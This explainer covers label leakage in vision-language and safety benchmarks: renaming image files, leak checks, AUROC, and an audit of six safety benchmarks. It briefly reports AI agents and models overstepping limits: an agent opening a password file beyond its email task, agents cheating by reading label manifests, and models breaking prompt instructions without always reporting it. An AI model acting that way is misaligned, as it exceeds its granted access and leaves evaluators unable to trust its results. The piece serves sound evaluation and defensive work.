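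The manifest should therefore be on a different machine, or at least outside the agent's environment. A read-only folder isn't enough, because the agent can still read the labels. Ideally, the agent's folder should contain one image at a time, so that the agent can't open other images or use the order of the files as a clue. The tester should also block web access if the images are public, and log every command to help find and discard answers the agent got by cheating.

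### Checks that don't depend on the renaming

Three checks can reveal leaks that remain after renaming the files, though each covers only some of the ways the answer could leak.

#### Predict the labels without the pictures

The tester can first check, without a vision-language model, whether a simple classifier can predict the label from each file's name, number, folder, dimensions, format, size in bytes and place in the test order. The classifier learns from some of the files, and the tester scores it on the rest. Copies of the same image, or images of the same patient, should all go in the same part of this split, because otherwise the classifier may succeed by recognising duplicates.

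Accuracy is one way to score the classifier. With 200 images, half of them cats, random guessing gets between about 43% and 57% right in 95% of cases, so a score of 55% is no sign of a leak. A more general method is to shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle. If the real score is no higher than most of the shuffled-label scores, the table shows no clear leak.

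Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It applies when a classifier gives each item a score instead of a definite answer. For a benchmark with safe and unsafe items, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one:

AUROC = (pairs with the unsafe item higher + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one unsafe and one safe item)

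AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one unsafe and one safe item, in which the unsafe item scores higher. If two unsafe items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe items score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsafe item scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that the scores separate the groups no better than chance, and 1 means that every unsafe item scores higher than every safe one. Unlike the share of correct answers, AUROC doesn't depend on where the tester draws the line between "safe" and "unsafe".

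AUROC can miss a pattern if the tester applies it directly to the file numbers. Suppose the cats have numbers 1–50 and 151–200, and the dogs have 51–150. A random dog has a higher number than a random cat half the time, so AUROC is 0.5. But anyone who knows the blocks can identify every animal from its file number. So the classifier has to be flexible enough to find blocks as well as simple trends.

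Random file names are better than edited ones, because a tester who only deletes label words could leave related clues behind. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) found a similar problem in captions that help models outline lesions in medical images. In one training set, the captions alone explained 77% of the variation in lesion size. Captions edited to hide the size still explained 37%, and captions paired with the wrong images explained none.

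#### Ask the model without the pictures

A classifier trained on the test set may find patterns that a vision-language model would never use, and it may miss associations that the model learned in training. The second check therefore uses the model itself. The tester removes the images and asks each question with no file name, with the original name and with the new name.

An evaluation can check for leaks by asking its questions without the images, once with no file names, once with the original names and once with the new ones. The score with no names is the baseline. If the original names raise it, they would have leaked answers. If the new names raise it by more than chance would explain, something is still wrong. The wording of the prompt, including any instruction to guess, should be the same in all three conditions. This check can still miss a name that helps only in combination with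 the picture, for example by confirming that the picture comes from a dataset the model has partly memorized.

#### Run a sample again under new names

For the third check, the tester gives a few hundred images a second set of random names and asks the same questions again. Some answers will change by chance, so the tester also repeats the questions with the first set of names. In a hypothetical test of 200 images, 8 answers might change when the names stay the same and 10 when the names are replaced, which would be no sign of a problem. If 30 answers changed with the new names, the random names would probably be affecting the answers.

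If accuracy also falls clearly under the new names, the first set may have leaked the labels. The second set must come from a fresh shuffle, because repeating the same mistake would produce the same leak. This check doesn't test image size or question wording, since neither changes.

### An audit of six safety benchmarks

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) audits six benchmarks and shows how much leaks can differ from one to the next. The benchmarks ask whether a request is safe in the situation shown in a picture. For example, a request for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains is safe if the picture shows a spot above a rail yard, but not if it shows the middle of the track.

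The researchers measured how well the labels could be predicted without the scene. First, they trained a classifier on the width, height, longest side, shape, number of bytes, JPEG quality and format of each image file. Then they gave 14 small open models only the written request and measured how strongly each model favoured "UNSAFE" over "SAFE". The file names weren't among the properties, so this is indirect evidence for the question of file names. The table gives the AUROC values:

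| Benchmark | File properties alone | Request alone, best model | Request alone, median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 0.879 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MSSBench embodied | 0.484 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| VSCBench | not measured (53.2% accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| ASIMOV | 0.477 | 0.758 | 0.650 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO, combined | 0.601 | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| HoliSafe | 0.578 | 0.914 | 0.831 |

#### HoliSafe: the request gives the answer

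On HoliSafe, file properties predicted the labels only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.578. The best model, Molmo2-O-7B, reached 0.914 from the request alone and 0.874 with the picture included. Seven of the 14 models separated safe from unsafe cases better without the picture. Renaming the files would not change this, because the requests would stay the same. Barrios and Barrios conclude that HoliSafe scores shouldn't be read as a measure of visual reasoning about situations.

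A safety benchmark can reasonably include requests that contain a strong clue, since some requests are dangerous in almost any setting and a good assistant should notice. The clue is a problem only when someone uses the score as evidence that a model understood the picture.

The low overall AUROC for file properties in HoliSafe is partly due to how the dataset reuses images. It uses 564 of them twice, once with a safe request and once with an unsafe one. A file property can't separate two cases that share the same file, so AUROC for these images is close to 0.5 by construction. For the 263 cases whose image had only one label, it was 0.866. Testers should calculate the score separately for images with one label and images with both.

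#### MSSBench chat: the image size gives the answer

In MSSBench chat, image size often gives the answer away, but the text alone can't, because each safe scene and its unsafe partner come with the same request. The safe pictures come from COCO, a standard photo collection, while the unsafe ones come from the web and tend to be larger. Labeling a picture unsafe if its longest side is more than 640 pixels, and safe otherwise, was right in 988 of 1,200 cases, or 82.3%.

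Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than this rule, with 88.4%. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol 74.2% and GPT-6 Luna 65.8%. A model could therefore score about 80% on this benchmark from image dimensions alone, but this doesn't show that the models used them. When the researchers fitted every picture into a square of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the AUROC of the two best open models fell only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.846 and from 0.860 to 0.853. Within either class, the five commercial models with case-by-case results also did not do clearly worse on the 212 cases where the rule fails.

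If a file name gives away the answer, a model's score could reflect the name, the image, or both. A tester has to remove the clue and measure again to find out whether the model relied on it.

The researchers also selected 88 pairs of scenes whose images matched in size. On these pairs the size rule was right exactly half the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 still came first, with 92.0%. The ranking of the open models changed considerably, with Qwen3.5-0.8B rising from 13th to 5th and the much larger Qwen3.5-9B falling from 4th to 9th. Some of this movement may be chance, because 88 pairs is a small sample. When the researchers retrained the file classifier on these pairs alone, it reached 0.597, so a weak clue may remain.

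#### What a file classifier can miss

In the combined MOSSBench and SIUO collection, the classifier scored only 0.601 using file properties. But each item's group determines its label. All 300 items in MOSSBench's benign group are safe, while its 244 contrast items and all 167 SIUO items are unsafe. A folder called "benign" would give away every safe label, and the classifier's score wouldn't reveal this because it didn't receive folder names. A check for leaks has to include all information that might reach the model.

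All the models in a comparison should get the images in the same way, or at least under equally uninformative paths. Two of the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, opened the images through Claude Code with a tool that takes a file path, while the other five received them through an API. If a benchmark's paths contain labels, a comparison like this could favour the models that receive the paths.

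### Should a test remove names or include them?

Random file names keep the name from hinting at what an image shows, but they make a test less like ordinary use. People upload photos called "passport_scan.jpg", and coding agents often choose files by name. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had to email a colleague about a project, and it opened a file called "private_server_information_and_passwords.json". *PrivacyPeek* attributes that choice entirely to the file's name. The file contained data, not an image, but the example shows that names affect what agents do. Developers who test only with random names won't find out how their product behaves when a name is misleading.

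An evaluation can test both recognition and robustness and report the results separately. Accuracy with random file names measures recognition. The robustness test gives the same images true and false names and measures how the answers change. In the invented test of 200 images, the model scored 80% with random names, 96% with true names and 50% with false ones. The average of the three, about 75%, measures neither what the model can recognise nor how well it would do in practice.

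To estimate accuracy in practice, a developer needs to know how often each kind of name occurs. Suppose 70% of the photos in a collection have meaningless names from a camera, 28% have true names and 2% have false ones:

0.70 × 80% + 0.28 × 96% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 84%

If only 10% of the names were true and 20% were false, the result would be about 76%. The calculation assumes that the photos are equally difficult and that false names in real use are as misleading as those in the test. Real mistakes, such as confusing two similar birds, may be more plausible than a tester's false names.

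#### Telling the model to ignore the name

Removing file names is a much stronger control than adding "ignore the file name" to the prompt, because a model can't use a name it never receives. The instruction works only if the model follows it, and the tester usually can't tell whether it did.

The evidence is indirect, but models sometimes break similar instructions. Kisel found that they sometimes answered with a label outside the list they were explicitly told to choose from. Cazzaniga told the Claude models that read the clocks to look at each image once, and to enlarge it at most once and only if they couldn't tell the hands apart. Three of the 17 readers reported that they had also measured the hands in pixels, which affected 56 of 845 images. Leaving those images out changed the main result only slightly, but Cazzaniga could check this only because the readers had reported the measuring.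 A model that uses a file name may not report it.

A robustness test can include the instruction as an extra condition to show whether users can protect themselves with a simple sentence. If an agent needs a path to open an image, the path should still be random.

### What to report

A sentence such as "we anonymised the images" doesn't let a reader judge whether the labels were hidden. A useful report includes:

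- where the images came from, and whether each source contains every label
- how the names were generated, and whether the images were shuffled first
- one complete request, with the file path and any text that the software added
- how the images were resized and saved, and which metadata remained
- what tools the model had, and which folders and websites it could reach
- the order of the images, and whether each had its own session
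- the results of the leak checks, including the no-image baseline
- accuracy under random names, separately from any results with true or false names

Researchers also have to decide whether to publish the manifest. Cazzaniga released every image, prompt and reading, along with a script that recalculates the results, so anyone can look for mistakes. But once a manifest is public, its random names identify the images, and a search engine can find those names and a future model can learn them. If a benchmark is meant for repeated use, researchers can avoid some of this by publishing the renaming script and creating new names for each evaluation. The images may still end up in training data, so it is most reliable to keep some of them private and use those to check the public score.
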